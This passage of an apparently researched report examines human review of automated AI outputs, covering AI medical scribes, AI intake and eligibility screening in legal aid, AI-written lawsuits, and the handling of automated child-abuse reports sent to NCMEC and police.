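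These are large improvements, but the clinicians had volunteered. No group used AI drafts without a scribe, so the study cannot separate the scribe's contribution from the software's. Mass General Brigham's *Hybrid Ambient Documentation Decreases After-Hours Work, Note Delays for Physicians* says a comparison of hybrid and AI-only programmes is still to come.

It is also unclear how much the scribes corrected. I.M. Matters says they reviewed and finalised the notes. Mass General Brigham says they entered the final note into the record by hand for the clinician to review. ScribeAmerica (2026), which sells scribe services, says they copied the AI's note into the record and the clinician then corrected it. If ScribeAmerica's account is right, the study mostly tested a service that saved clinicians some clerical work, and it gives little support for having scribes correct errors before the clinician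 reviews the note.

In an older simulation, 24 clinicians judged notes written by a machine, by a machine with a medical resident editing its output, and by a resident alone. They liked the resident's own notes best and the edited notes second best, according to EHRIntelligence's *Humans Top Digital Scribes For Better EHR Documentation*. The software was far weaker than today's, and a medical resident knows more medicine than most scribes, so the ranking may not hold now.

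Vendors make stronger claims. ScribeEMR says clients using its hybrid model have cut documentation time by up to 60%, but acknowledges that the figure is its own and not from an independently controlled study. Most clients may have saved much less, since 60% is the maximum. Finished notes typically arrive one to two hours after the visit, according to ScribeEMR's *AI Medical Scribing*, while an AI draft arrives within seconds. Clinicians who wait for the scribe's version will remember less of the visit when they check it, so the scribe has to catch enough errors to make up for that.

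Even without AI, the case for human scribes rests more on saving time than on improving notes. In a survey of physicians who used virtual human scribes, about half said the scribe reduced their documentation time, but only 24% said their notes improved (AMA's *Virtual scribes cut physician EHR burdens by 16%*).

A trial could settle much of this by randomly assigning visits to the three arrangements and comparing the signed notes with recordings. The reviewers would need to judge every note by the same standard, without knowing which arrangement produced it. They would also have to ask clinicians about examinations that the recordings did not capture.

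Software may eventually do part of the scribe's checking. In a companion study to the audit, AI models checking notes were fairly good at detecting added or altered content but close to chance at detecting omissions. The best method caught 36.9% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of clean ones. If 180 of 1,000 notes had an omission, it would catch 66 of them, miss 114 and raise about 51 false alarms. Those rates come from a purpose-built test, and Fox and colleagues warn that the settings behind them do not carry over to real products.

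This also weakens one reassuring result from the stepped-wedge trial, in which an AI model gave the notes an average of 4.57 out of 5 for thoroughness. If models are poor at noticing what is missing, a high score from one is weak evidence that the notes were thorough.

### Interpreted visits and safety-net clinics

Clinics that serve poor or uninsured patients often have few staff and many patients who speak little English. Little evidence on AI scribes comes from these clinics. *Beyond Time Saved*, which proposes a framework for evaluating AI documentation, describes the effect of AI scribes on workload as varying by setting, so results from other clinics may not carry over. In the stepped-wedge trial, 98.1% of visits were with patients who preferred English. None of the trials described here reports separate results for community health centres.

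Physicians may also avoid using AI scribes in harder visits. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, another review, describes an academic emergency department where physicians used an AI scribe in 11.2% of eligible visits. A few enthusiasts accounted for most of that use, and it was concentrated in less urgent visits without an interpreter. Average results from that department would be a poor guide to results in a clinic where half the patients need an interpreter.

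Interpreters can introduce errors that the usual review cannot catch. Suppose a patient says in Spanish that the pain comes twice a week, and the interpreter says twice a day. The AI scribe writes "twice a day", and a clinician who speaks only English signs the note because it matches what they heard. An English-speaking scribe with a transcript of the interpreter's words would also approve it. Only someone who understands both languages and can hear the patient could catch the mistake.

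*Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* examined simulated English and Spanish visits and found that AI scribes carried interpreters' errors into the notes. How often this happened depended on who was speaking and the type of error. The researchers knew of no earlier study on this, although more than 26 million people in the United States prefer a language other than English.

A bilingual scribe who corrects AI drafts might therefore be more useful to a safety-net clinic than to the academic practices where most of the research has taken place. Nobody appears to have tested this.

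### Cost per clinician

*Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* notes that human scribes are expensive to hire and train, and that many leave quickly. Afshar and Baumann report that after the University of Wisconsin's health system introduced an AI scribe, the number of clinicians using virtual human scribes fell from 250 to 35, and costs fell by $4.4 million. This suggests a saving of roughly $20,000 for each clinician who stopped using one, though their slides do not specify the period or whether the figure allows for the cost of the AI software.

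AI scribes also bring in some money. In the five-site comparison, adopters saw about one more patient every two weeks, which was worth roughly $167 a month per clinician. That income would cover the software only if the software cost less than that. A clinic whose funding does not rise with the number of visits would not get this income, though its clinicians might still go home earlier.

By a rough calculation from the emergency department figures, a human scribe saves a physician about 66 minutes over an eight-hour shift with 20 visits, and an AI scribe saves about 32. Counting only the time saved, a human scribe who is present for the whole shift is worth the cost only if the physician's hourly cost is more than about seven times the scribe's. Compared with an AI scribe, a human saves only 34 more minutes, so the ratio has to be about 14 to one, ignoring the price of the software.

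A hybrid service can be cheaper because the scribe does not have to sit through the visit. If the scribe spends five minutes on each draft, twenty notes take 100 minutes, and one scribe can serve nearly five clinicians. If carefully comparing each draft with the transcript takes 15 minutes, the same scribe can serve only one or two clinicians. Neither the Massachusetts study nor the older simulation reports how long the corrections took or what they cost per clinician. A clinic comparing prices should ask how many minutes the scribe spends on each note. A very cheap service may skip the comparison with the transcript, which is how a scribe would find an allergy missing from the note.

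## Sorting requests for legal aid with AI and human review

A clinician can check an AI draft against their memory of the visit, but a legal aid worker knows only what the caller says, and callers often don't know which facts matter. A tenant may talk about a broken heater for ten minutes before mentioning a court hearing on Thursday.

### From the first call to a decision

After the intake worker gathers the facts and checks for conflicts, eligibility and deadlines, someone in the office decides what to offer. A lawyer can take the whole case or give brief advice, or the office can send self-help material or refer the caller elsewhere.

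Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Legal Aid Intake & Screening AI* (2025) describes intake at the Legal Aid Society of San Bernardino, in California, where staff apply more than 30 eligibility rules and use scripts of up to seven pages. An interview can take 20 to 30 minutes. Across the United States, legal aid organisations received nearly two million requests in 2022 and turned away about half for lack of resources.

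Stanford students designed an AI intake assistant for the San Bernardino office. They first considered a tool that would draft emergency motions to stop a lockout, but a tenant could lose their home if a motion contained a mistake, and the tool would have needed the intake facts anyway. The table shows how offices might divide the work, based on the students' design and a pilot in Virginia.

| Step | What the software does | What a person keeps | Why |
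|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the facts | Interviews the applicant and writes a summary | Confirming the key facts | A wrong date or name can follow the case to court |
| Check for conflicts | Searches the office's records | Resolving unclear matches | Different people can share a name |
| Check eligibility | Applies simple tests, such as county and income | Exceptions and all refusals | A wrongly refused person may get no help at all |
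| Name the problem | Asks follow-up questions and suggests a category | Correcting it and looking for other problems | Applicants often have more than one |
| Spot deadlines | Asks about court papers and flags urgent cases | Working out the deadline and acting on it | Missing it can lose the case |
| Choose the help | Books appointments and sends self-help links | Deciding whether to advise or represent | This takes legal judgment and knowledge of the office's workload |

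### Virginia's pilot

Virginia Legal Aid Society's phone line handles about 18,000 calls a year, and callers have waited about two hours on average. Seven paralegals and two attorneys staff it, according to Paladin's *Triage, Referral, and Intake the AI Way*.

In the Virginia Legal Aid Society's pilot, an AI agent interviews the caller aloud. Software enters the answers in the office's records and checks for conflicts of interest, and a paralegal then accepts or revises a summary. These details come from Citizen Portal's *Virginia Legal Aid Society pilots voice-based AI intake after $900,000 gift* (2026), an AI-written summary of a conference session. By the time of the session, the AI part had cost only about $30,000. On 30 January 2026 the system was not yet taking public calls, so its effect on waiting times was unknown.

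With 250 working days a year, 18,000 calls come to 72 a day. The minutes per call below are hypothetical.

| Staff time per call | What it might cover | Staff hours a day | Share for each of seven paralegals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Skimming the summary | 6 | 51 minutes |
| 10 minutes | Checking the summary against the transcript | 12 | 1 hour 43 minutes |
| 20 minutes | Checking it and calling the person back | 24 | 3 hours 26 minutes |
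| 25 minutes | Doing the whole interview without AI | 30 | 4 hours 17 minutes |

A careful review with a callback would save only a fifth of the time. Skimming would save four-fifths, but a paralegal who skims a summary is unlikely to notice a missing hearing date.

Even without AI, the interviews would take 30 of the roughly 50 hours that seven paralegals work in a day, so the long wait must come partly from calls arriving in bursts and from the paralegals' other work. An AI agent can talk to many callers at once, so it could remove the phone queue even if it saved no staff time. Callers would then wait for a paralegal's review, but they wouldn't have to stay on the line, and the paralegals could take the urgent cases first.

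A shorter queue may also attract people who now give up. At ten minutes per review, calls could rise to two and a half times the current number before the paralegals again had 30 hours of work a day. The attorneys would be overwhelmed much sooner. Local managing attorneys can close intake for a type of case when they have too many, much as curl closed its reporting channel in July.

### AI that names the problem but does not decide

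Mid-Missouri Legal Services gives AI a smaller job. It serves 11 mostly rural counties with 19 staff, five of them on intake, who used to work through long lists of callbacks that people often didn't answer. Applicants can now describe their problem online and pick a time for an interview. If they agree to use AI, it suggests a legal category, which they can correct. The consent box is ticked in advance, and the explanation beside it says that AI will not affect eligibility decisions, according to Citizen Portal's *Mid Missouri Legal Services uses AI to classify online intake* (2026). (Paladin's account of the same session says that the tool also checks eligibility, which contradicts the notice.)

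A wrong category does little damage here because a staff member still interviews the applicant. In Virginia, the paralegal may accept a summary without having spoken to the caller, so the review has to catch more errors. Mid-Missouri's appointment booking also deals with missed calls without using AI.

Simple software often puts requests for legal help in the wrong category. The team behind Fetch, a classifier for an Oregon lawyer-referral service, tested it on about 400 examples from real intake records. Keyword matching chose the right category about 54% of the time and an older machine-learning tool about 60%, according to Citizen Portal's *Legal-tech panel lays out practical testing methods for AI* (2026). The team got better results by having several models vote and letting Fetch ask up to three follow-up questions.

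### How well AI applies eligibility rules

An earlier Missouri pilot did use AI to judge eligibility. Tenants described their problem on a phone or computer, and the tool told them whether they probably qualified before they joined the phone queue. *Getting in the Door* (Steenhuis and Westermann, 2024) tested eight models on 16 tenants' stories under the rules of three legal aid programmes. Each model could accept the tenant, deny help or ask a question.

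The 384 answers included 83 needless questions, 49 wrong acceptances and three wrong denials. The researchers had told the models to avoid turning away people who qualified, which made the models less useful as filters. Together, the models denied help in only 44% of the cases where they should have. The best model, GPT-4-turbo, correctly denied help in 19 of 25 such cases and wrongly denied one of the 18 tenants it should have accepted.

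Mid-Missouri's rules were the hardest, and GPT-4-turbo gave the expected answer in 11 of 16 cases. Today's models would probably do better. But an office's priorities can change from week to week, and even the best model will apply an outdated rule if nobody updates the text.

The people who set the expected answers also made mistakes. They had marked for denial a tenant whose landlord had threatened eviction over a support animal. GPT-4-turbo instead generated a request for more details, correctly applying the Kansas City programme's policy of helping tenants at risk of eviction even before a court case begins.

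A managing attorney reviewed 11 longer conversations with the tool and judged the overall result correct in eight. The tool had missed a useful follow-up question in seven of the conversations. It also failed to recognise how serious a flimsy door or lock can be.

The Stanford students' assistant agreed with human experts on eligibility in about 90% of test cases and never turned away an eligible applicant. The lack of wrongful refusals is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the students had designed the assistant to leave refusals to staff. They also tested it on only 16 scenarios. Even if all 16 applicants had been eligible, a tool that wrongly refused one person in six would have had about a 5% chance of making no wrongful refusals in the test.

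In one scenario, the assistant's summary covered an eviction but did not flag the mould in the flat, which might have given the tenant a separate claim. San Bernardino staff suggested reading the key facts back to the client. This would catch a wrong date, but to catch a missed claim, the reviewer needs the transcript and enough legal knowledge to recognise that the mould might support one.

### Setting the review threshold

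If an AI tool wrongly sends someone to a lawyer, the lawyer usually finds out early in the conversation and loses perhaps half an hour. But a person the tool wrongly turns away may never return, and the office may never learn of the mistake.

Suppose 1,000 people apply, 600 of them eligible, and the tool refuses people without review at the rates GPT-4-turbo showed in the Missouri test. It would correctly refuse 304 people and wrongly refuse 33. If a review takes ten minutes, the office would save 56 hours, or about 1.7 hours for each eligible person refused. Few offices would accept that. The wrongful-refusal rate is based on a single error, so the true rate could be much lower, but even at a tenth of that rate the office would save only about 15 hours for each eligible person refused.

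More generally, suppose a review takes c minutes and a wrong decision does as much harm as wasting L minutes of staff time. If the decision has a probability q of being wrong, leaving it unreviewed does as much harm, on average, as wasting qL minutes. A review that reliably catches the error is worthwhile when q is greater than c/L. The figures below for review time and harm are hypothetical.

| AI's proposed decision | Review time | Cost if wrong | Review if the chance of error is above |
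|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a tenant who has a court date | 10 minutes | 20 hours | 0.8% |
| Refuse someone with a minor dispute | 10 minutes | 2 hours | 8.3% |
| Send someone to a lawyer | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 33% |

In the example, about 10% of the refusals were wrong, so a person should review all of them. If there were a tenth as many errors, about 1.1% of refusals would be wrong, and the office could stop reviewing those in minor cases. It needs to review only the doubtful acceptances, though a review can also catch a missed deadline.

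Choosing L is the hard part. When an office is already full, wrongly refusing one eligible person usually means that someone else gets the place, so the number of people helped may not change. The harm then depends on how much more the refused person stood to lose than the person who was helped. It is small if both have similar disputes over a deposit, and very large if the refused person loses their home while the office helps someone else recover a deposit. This is a good reason to have a person review every request involving a court date, a lockout or a threat of violence, whatever eligibility result the tool gives.

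An applicant who can't understand the AI's questions may close the page without ever being refused. The Stanford Legal Design Lab recommends watching for groups that drop out unusually often, such as people with limited English, and always offering a way to reach a person. It also recommends reviewing at least a sample of refusals. The office should check that reviewers read the cases, since people tend to accept a machine's recommendation.

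### Testing before launch and auditing afterwards

The first field study of generative AI in legal aid, published in 2024, tested how to introduce the tools. Legal Services Corporation's *Results from the First Field Study of AI for Legal Aid* describes how Colleen Chien and Miriam Kim gave all participants one to two months of access to paid AI tools. A randomly chosen group also received support, including office hours and examples from colleagues, and had significantly better outcomes. Because everyone had the tools, the study shows the value of the support, not of AI itself. It measured how much staff used the tools and what they thought of them, so it does not show whether clients got better help.

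AI has since become common in legal aid. Legal Talk Network's *Why Is Legal Aid Embracing AI Faster Than Other Legal Professionals* (2025) reports a 2025 survey in which 74% of legal aid organisations were using AI for some purpose, not necessarily intake. That is twice the rate for generative AI in the wider profession. Behnke's study of intake tools drew on 27 interviews, according to RAILS (2026), a Duke centre for responsible AI in legal services. They cover practical matters such as data security, winning over staff and paying for a tool after its first grant. The interviews can show what offices are building but not how many applicants a tool wrongly turns away.

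Lone Star Legal Aid, which handles about 25,000 cases a year in Texas, is building three chatbots with different levels of risk. Juris helps staff with legal research, LSLAsks answers their administrative questions, and Navi helps the public work out whether they have a legal problem and where to go. The Legal Services Corporation's *A Texas legal services organization built three AI chatbots* explains that the developers instruct the bots to say when they lack the information to answer. A lawyer can check an answer from Juris, but a tenant using Navi may have nobody to ask whether its answer is right. In February 2026, Lone Star was still discussing tests of Navi with other institutions, according to Ayala's *Building Smarter Access to Justice* (2026).

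People's Law School, a Canadian legal education group, has a more developed method for testing its chatbot, Beagle Plus. Before launch, staff prepared 42 questions with ideal answers and scored the bot's replies for safety and value. Since then, an AI model has scored conversations and flagged some for people to check. Citizen Portal's summary of the testing session recommends choosing conversations for human review by sampling or severity, because reading them all takes too long. Beagle Plus had handled more than 15,000 conversations by January 2026, and its content-review team amounts to less than half a full-time job.

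A fixed set of questions is useful because staff can rerun it whenever the model or the law changes. But even a perfect score on 42 typical questions would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 7%. Real users also leave out facts and mix several problems together, so offices still need the audits after launch. The audits should include conversations that the AI scorer did not flag, to find the problems it misses.

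More recently, Keith Porcaro and his students at Duke audited a family-law chatbot run by Nevada's courts, rating its answers in 1,462 user sessions. About 46% were helpful and gave the user a next step, while 1% were harmful, meaning that following them might hurt the user (Duke Law's *Making AI Legal Self-Help Tools More Useful* (2026)). Nobody reviewed the answers before users saw them, so the audit could improve later answers but could not protect the users in the roughly 15 sessions with harmful ones. Porcaro argues for comparing such a bot with the other help available, since the alternative for many users may be a search engine or nothing.

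### AI-written lawsuits

People who can't get a lawyer can now ask a chatbot to write their lawsuit. Arbel (2025), in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, warned that gains in access to the courts might be offset by losses in the delivery of justice, because cheap legal documents still take judges' time.

The federal courts are seeing many more cases from people without lawyers. For about two decades, people without lawyers brought or defended roughly 11% of civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases. That share reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year, according to *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026). The number of cases rose to 41,490, from an average of 23,210 before 2023. Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs, mostly in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where writing the complaint is a large part of the work. In a random sample, the share of complaints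 containing AI-generated text rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026.

Shah and Levy do not claim to prove that AI caused the increase. Everyone gained access to it at about the same time, so they had no comparison group. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* criticises their AI detector because the benchmark they cite did not include legal text and such tools can wrongly flag people writing in a second language. However, the detector flagged only one of 800 complaints from before the AI period. This is good evidence that it rarely flags human-written complaints, though it may miss some AI-written ones.

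Each case also creates more work. By mid-2025, the average case involving someone without a lawyer produced 23.3 docket entries in its first 180 days, up from 16.9. An entry might be a motion, a response, an order or a hearing date. Because the number of cases also grew, total entries per court rose by 158%. Some entries take a clerk a minute and others take a judge days, so judges' and clerks' hours may have grown by more or less than that. Cases are not ending any faster, and courts can't hire more judges themselves, because Congress sets the number.

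AI seems to make complaints look better without making them more successful. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) found that, among complaints by people without lawyers, those with signs of AI writing contained more citations but were dismissed more often (61.1% against 53.6%). They were also more likely to come from first-time filers, so a few habitual litigants can't explain the trend. AI may have helped people file weak claims that they would previously have dropped, rather than weakening the cases themselves.

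Overall results have barely changed. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) cites Shah and Levy's finding that courts dismissed about 60% of these cases before AI and 63% since, while settlements rose from roughly 20% to 23%. People without lawyers still win fewer than 1% of cases. But if those rates hold across all the new cases, about twice as many people now get a settlement each year, which benefits some of them even if the settlements are small.

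The new plaintiffs are not necessarily people whom legal aid turned away. Cohen-Sasson found that the increase does not closely match the poorest groups. Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* quotes one plaintiff, a software engineering manager at Google named Zhong, who called AI "a game changer" for someone who speaks English as a second language and has no legal training. Many legal aid clients, by contrast, are tenants defending themselves in state courts, and the number of federal defendants without lawyers has fallen slightly.

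There is less evidence from state courts, and it is more recent. Stanford researchers found signs of AI writing in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties, excluding debt collection cases, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026). That figure includes lawsuits written by lawyers.

Invented citations add to the work because someone has to look for each case before concluding that it does not exist. Lee (2026), in *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain*, reports that attorneys in the mortgage industry complain of made-up cases and long-discredited arguments in lawsuits by people without lawyers. Their firms are often the ones being sued, so they may not be describing typical lawsuits. Lawyers also submit invented citations, with at least 1,000 known incidents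 by April 2026 (Saxena, 2026, *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*).

Some courts have started limiting what they will read. In November, a Florida appeals court prohibited a disbarred attorney from filing further documents for himself in his case after he allegedly "flooded" the trial court, often with AI-generated papers (Hill (2026), *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*). In British Columbia, Justice Susan Griffin warned that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to such filings (Mach (2026), *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*). Like a strict filter on vulnerability reports, a ban saves time but may keep out a valid claim.

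### Who may give legal advice

In the United States, people who are not lawyers can generally give legal information but not legal advice. A court clerk can explain what a form is for and when it is due, but usually can't advise a particular person on what to do. Paralegals in legal aid offices work under a lawyer's supervision, and a few states license other professionals to advise on certain kinds of cases.

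Intake conversations easily cross this line. If a tenant asked how to stop an eviction, the San Bernardino assistant was supposed to record the question for an attorney. But when someone asked what an "unlawful detainer" was (a landlord's lawsuit to evict), it defined the term, although the students had not planned for it to explain the law. The definition was decent, but a general answer can be wrong for California. Stanford Legal Design Lab considers the risk of unlicensed legal practice low as long as the tool only gathers facts, but notes that wrongly telling someone they don't qualify can do harm without being legal advice. Porcaro doubts that calling a chatbot's answers "information" settles the matter, because people who turn to a legal aid organisation expect more than that.

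The same rules limit what self-help staff and court navigators (trained guides who are not lawyers) can do about AI-written filings. They can explain which form to use and show someone how to check that a cited case exists, but they usually can't say whether the claim is worth bringing, which may be what a plaintiff with a weak case most needs to know.

Shah and Levy cite experiments in which legal assistance improved people's results, while Cohen-Sasson cites research suggesting that superficial help often does not. Neither of their data sets records whether a plaintiff had visited a self-help centre. As a rough estimate, if such help lowered the dismissal rate for AI-written complaints to that of other complaints, courts would dismiss 75 fewer of every 1,000 AI-written complaints but still dismiss 536. To do much better, plaintiffs would probably need someone allowed to assess their claims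 before they file.

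## Passing automated child-abuse reports to police

Federal law requires the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) to run the CyberTipline and platforms to report to it. NCMEC can't close it temporarily, the way legal aid offices can close intake when they are full or curl closed its reporting channel for a month. It has therefore had to cope with machine-generated volume for more than a decade, much longer than most other intermediaries.

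### From a platform to a police unit

Most reports begin with software. A platform can calculate a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each file a user uploads and compare it with the hashes of known abuse images. It may also use a classifier, a model that estimates whether a new image or conversation is abusive. If the software flags something, the company sends NCMEC a report with details of the user. An employee may not have looked at the file first.

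While sorting the reports, NCMEC's analysts label new files with details such as the apparent age of the children, and software recognises the same files when they arrive again. This saves a lot of work and spares staff from viewing the same material repeatedly. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, fewer than half of the 29.4 million images that companies sent in 2025 were unique, and only 28% of the 26.3 million videos were.

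In the United States, the reports go mainly to 61 Internet Crimes Against Children task forces, regional networks of police and prosecutors. Officers there decide which reports to pursue, identify the account holders and investigate.

NCMEC calls a report a *referral* if the company has supplied enough information for police to act on, usually user details, the imagery and a possible location. It calls a report *informational* if the company has supplied too little, or if the image is a viral one that many people have already reported.

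| CyberTipline in 2025 | Reports |
|---|---|
| Total | 21.3 million |
| From the public | 170,193 |
| Linked to the United States | More than 2 million |
| Linked to a particular US state | 1.9 million |
| Referrals | More than 18.8 million |
| Informational | More than 4.5 million |
| Escalated as urgent | More than 53,000 |

Referrals and informational reports add up to more than the total, and NCMEC does not explain why. Referrals make up between 81% and 88% of reports, depending on which total is right.

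Police find far fewer of these reports useful. In New Mexico, the commander of the state's task force testified that most of Meta's reports were "junk tips". Investigators closed 28% of Facebook reports and 36% of Instagram reports because they did not have enough information to open an investigation, according to The Washington Times (2026). Neither source gives a national rate for all platforms, and the commander was a witness for a state that was suing Meta. But NCMEC categorizes a report by what the company put in it, and a report can contain a name, an image and a location without describing a crime.

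NCMEC's report does not include staffing figures, so it is hard to compare this volume with the capacity to handle it. As a rough guide, if the 1.9 million reports linked to a state were spread evenly over the 61 task forces, each task force would get about 31,000 a year, or 85 a day. Reading them at ten minutes each would take nearly three full-time officers, not counting any time spent on investigation.

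About one report in 400 is urgent enough for NCMEC to escalate, and missing one of these could leave a child in danger.

### Why yearly totals are hard to compare

Reports to the CyberTipline fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024. More than half of this drop came from a change in counting. In March 2024 Meta began *bundling* its reports, which means combining those about one viral item, such as a meme, into fewer reports that still list every user and incident. Souras (2025), in *Testimony of Yiota Souras*, told Congress on NCMEC's behalf that the 2024 reports covered 29.2 million incidents, so bundling explains 8.7 million of the 15.7 million drop.

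The other 7 million was a real fall in what platforms reported. Facebook sent about 6.9 million fewer reports, even after adjusting for bundling. Souras thinks the most likely cause is end-to-end encryption, which Facebook made the default in Messenger and which prevents the company from scanning messages. The fall probably means that Facebook could detect less abuse, so it isn't evidence that abuse declined.

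The total rose slightly in 2025, to 21.3 million, but that figure includes almost 1.1 million reports that Amazon later retracted as false. Without them, the total would have been about 20.2 million, a little below 2024.

Changes in the law also affect the number of reports. The REPORT Act of 2024 required companies to report child sex trafficking and online enticement (adults contacting children for sexual purposes) as well as abuse material. Platforms' trafficking reports rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). Most of that increase is probably due to the new requirement.

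Figures for 2026 may also fall because an exemption that had allowed platforms to scan for abuse material in the European Union expired on 3 April. When the ban on such scanning first took effect in December 2020, reports for EU countries fell by about 58%, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*.

### When police need a warrant to open a file

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. If a platform's employee has already looked at a file, police can generally open it without a warrant, because they are only repeating what the company did. If only software has examined the file, opening it may count as a new search.

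Two appeals rulings established this in much of the western United States. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software had matched one of four images attached to an email, and an NCMEC analyst opened the email and all four attachments. The Tenth Circuit, whose territory includes New Mexico, ruled that NCMEC was a government body or acting as one, and that it had searched more than AOL had. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched four images in a user's email, but no employee had viewed them there. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, ruled that police needed a warrant to open them, even though Google staff had previously seen apparently identical images.

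Appeals courts in two other regions have allowed police to open files without a warrant after a hash match, so whether police need one can depend on where the case is heard.

In New Mexico, about 75% of Meta's reports require a warrant, a higher share than for any other platform. The task force commander gave this figure in the state's lawsuit against Meta. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) attributes the burden to Meta's practice of sending reports without human review.

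Suppose an employee takes two minutes to check a report, and a warrant takes two hours of officers' and judges' time. For every 100 reports, Meta saves two and a half hours by skipping the check on 75, and New Mexico spends 150 hours on warrants if it pursues all 75.

Meta sent nearly 11 million reports in 2025. At two minutes each, checking them all would take about 200 full-time employees. Only 9% of all CyberTipline reports that year were linked to the United States. If Meta's share was similar, it could check only the American ones with about 18 people. That seems affordable for Meta, which says it has spent more than $30 billion on safety and security over the past decade (Meta, 2026).

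Checking reports would also be hard on the employees, who would have to look at disturbing material. The check saves an officer from viewing the file and applying for a warrant if the report is false, but it adds another viewing if the report is real and police pursue it, because an officer still has to view the file. Checking therefore helps most with classifiers' findings, which are more likely to be wrong than a match with a well-vetted hash.

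In August 2026 the New Mexico judge ordered Meta to have a person review users' own reports of child sexual exploitation within 48 hours. This requirement doesn't cover the automated detections that cause the warrant problem. Meta said it would appeal, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026).

### Complaints about tips since 2024

Police were already struggling when Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) of the Stanford Internet Observatory published an interview study of the system. Officers had trouble telling which reports might lead them to a child in danger. Many platforms left out important details, NCMEC was slow to improve its technology, and privacy law limited what NCMEC and police could do with a report.

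Since then, the mix of reports has changed. Reports of online enticement rose from 186,000 in 2023 to 1.4 million in 2025. Many of these are about conversations, which a company can't check against a list of known images. Somebody has to judge what the conversation means and whether one of the people in it is a child.

Meta's age classifier looks for users who say they are adults but are probably minors. Police told Meta that they could not get a judge's approval to request account records because its reports did not explain why it thought a user was a child. Since March 2025, Meta has included at least 30 messages in text-based reports, in case the user mentions their age. In December it also began labelling cases where the classifier's guess is the only evidence of age.

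In March 2026 NCMEC sent the Senate Judiciary Committee a list of complaints about eight companies, which together had sent 81% of the previous year's reports. Nearly 1.2 million of Meta's reports about enticement and trafficking had "consistency and quality issues", according to the committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). Meta had also sent duplicates and violent content unrelated to children.

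Meta replied that it had fixed the duplicates and the violent content, and that some of the overload was NCMEC's fault. In September 2025 the two had agreed on a new category for less serious sexual conversations, which NCMEC would mark as informational. The following January, Meta discovered that a coding error at NCMEC was sending these reports straight to the task forces. Meta said that correcting the error cut the number of reports task forces received about matters other than abuse material by around 45%. Meta was defending itself against NCMEC's criticism, so this figure needs independent confirmation. If it is accurate, the coding error at the intermediary caused a large part of the police's extra work.

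NCMEC also complained that Meta had failed 11 times to escalate a child's suicidal thoughts. Meta answered that NCMEC had asked it to limit such escalations to the most urgent cases. Both requests are reasonable, but they conflict, because escalating fewer cases makes the urgent queue easier to handle but raises the risk of missing a child who needs help.

The other companies' reports had more basic faults. The right-hand column comes from the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026).

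| Company | Reports in 2025 | NCMEC's complaint | Change by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapchat | 752,000 | Police considered more than 80% of the reports they gave feedback on unusable | Adds more chat history and evidence that the suspect knew the child's age |
| Discord | 490,000 | Chat reports lacked account or location details | Includes these details or makes them available to police |
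| X.AI | 135,000 | More than 90% were at first unusable because they said too little about the user | Sent its past reports again with fuller details |
| Grindr | 111,000 | Only 4% included any location information | Resent about 7,000 reports and promised about 54,000 more |

The Snapchat figure may exaggerate the problem, since officers may be more likely to comment on bad reports. By August, NCMEC said all eight companies had significantly improved their reporting. But the committee's summary gives no new figure for the share of reports police can use, and the committee had an interest in presenting its inquiry as a success.

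### Amazon's million false reports

Amazon provided the clearest case of over-reporting. In 2025 it scanned images and videos from the public web before using them to train AI models, and automatically reported 1,098,047 possible matches with known abuse material. Employees later reviewed the matches and confirmed 4,376, or 0.4% (Amazon (2026)).

Amazon deliberately set its scanner to flag too much, according to a statement quoted in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. This makes sense for cleaning training data, where wrongly deleting a harmless picture does almost no harm. But Amazon used the same threshold to decide what to report, and a false report can waste an analyst's time. It could have kept the loose filter for deletion but had people check the results before reporting them, as it now does for material from the public web.

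By contrast, totals published by Amazon and its subsidiaries imply that all 22,124 of their other reports in 2025 were confirmed.

None of Amazon's million reports included enough information to find a suspect or a location, so they probably reached few local investigators. But they misled the public about AI. They made up more than two-thirds of the 1.5 million reports that NCMEC counted in 2025 as having some connection to generative AI. The reporting form had a single "Generative AI" box, which a company could tick for old images found in training data or for new images made by AI (Techdirt's *Six Months Of 'AI CSAM Crisis' Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*).

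AI-made abuse material is still a problem for police. NCMEC counted more than 182,000 reports in 2025 of people possessing, making or trying to make such material. Investigators who receive a realistic image may have to work out whether it shows a real child before they know whether there is anyone to rescue.

### The effects of a single mandatory channel

Just over 300 companies sent reports in 2025, and NCMEC works with police in 170 countries and territories. If every company dealt with every country separately, they would need about 51,000 connections, compared with about 470 through NCMEC. A central desk can also recognise when several companies have reported the same image. Shared coordinating bodies may eventually spot duplicate reports of software flaws in the same way.

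However, a fault or backlog at the central desk can affect every police unit at once, as the routing error apparently did. NCMEC's annual report gives the average time platforms take to remove an image after a notice (2.6 days), but not how long a report waits before police can see it. In emergencies, platforms can bypass the central desk. Meta, for example, contacts first responders directly when it believes someone is in imminent danger.

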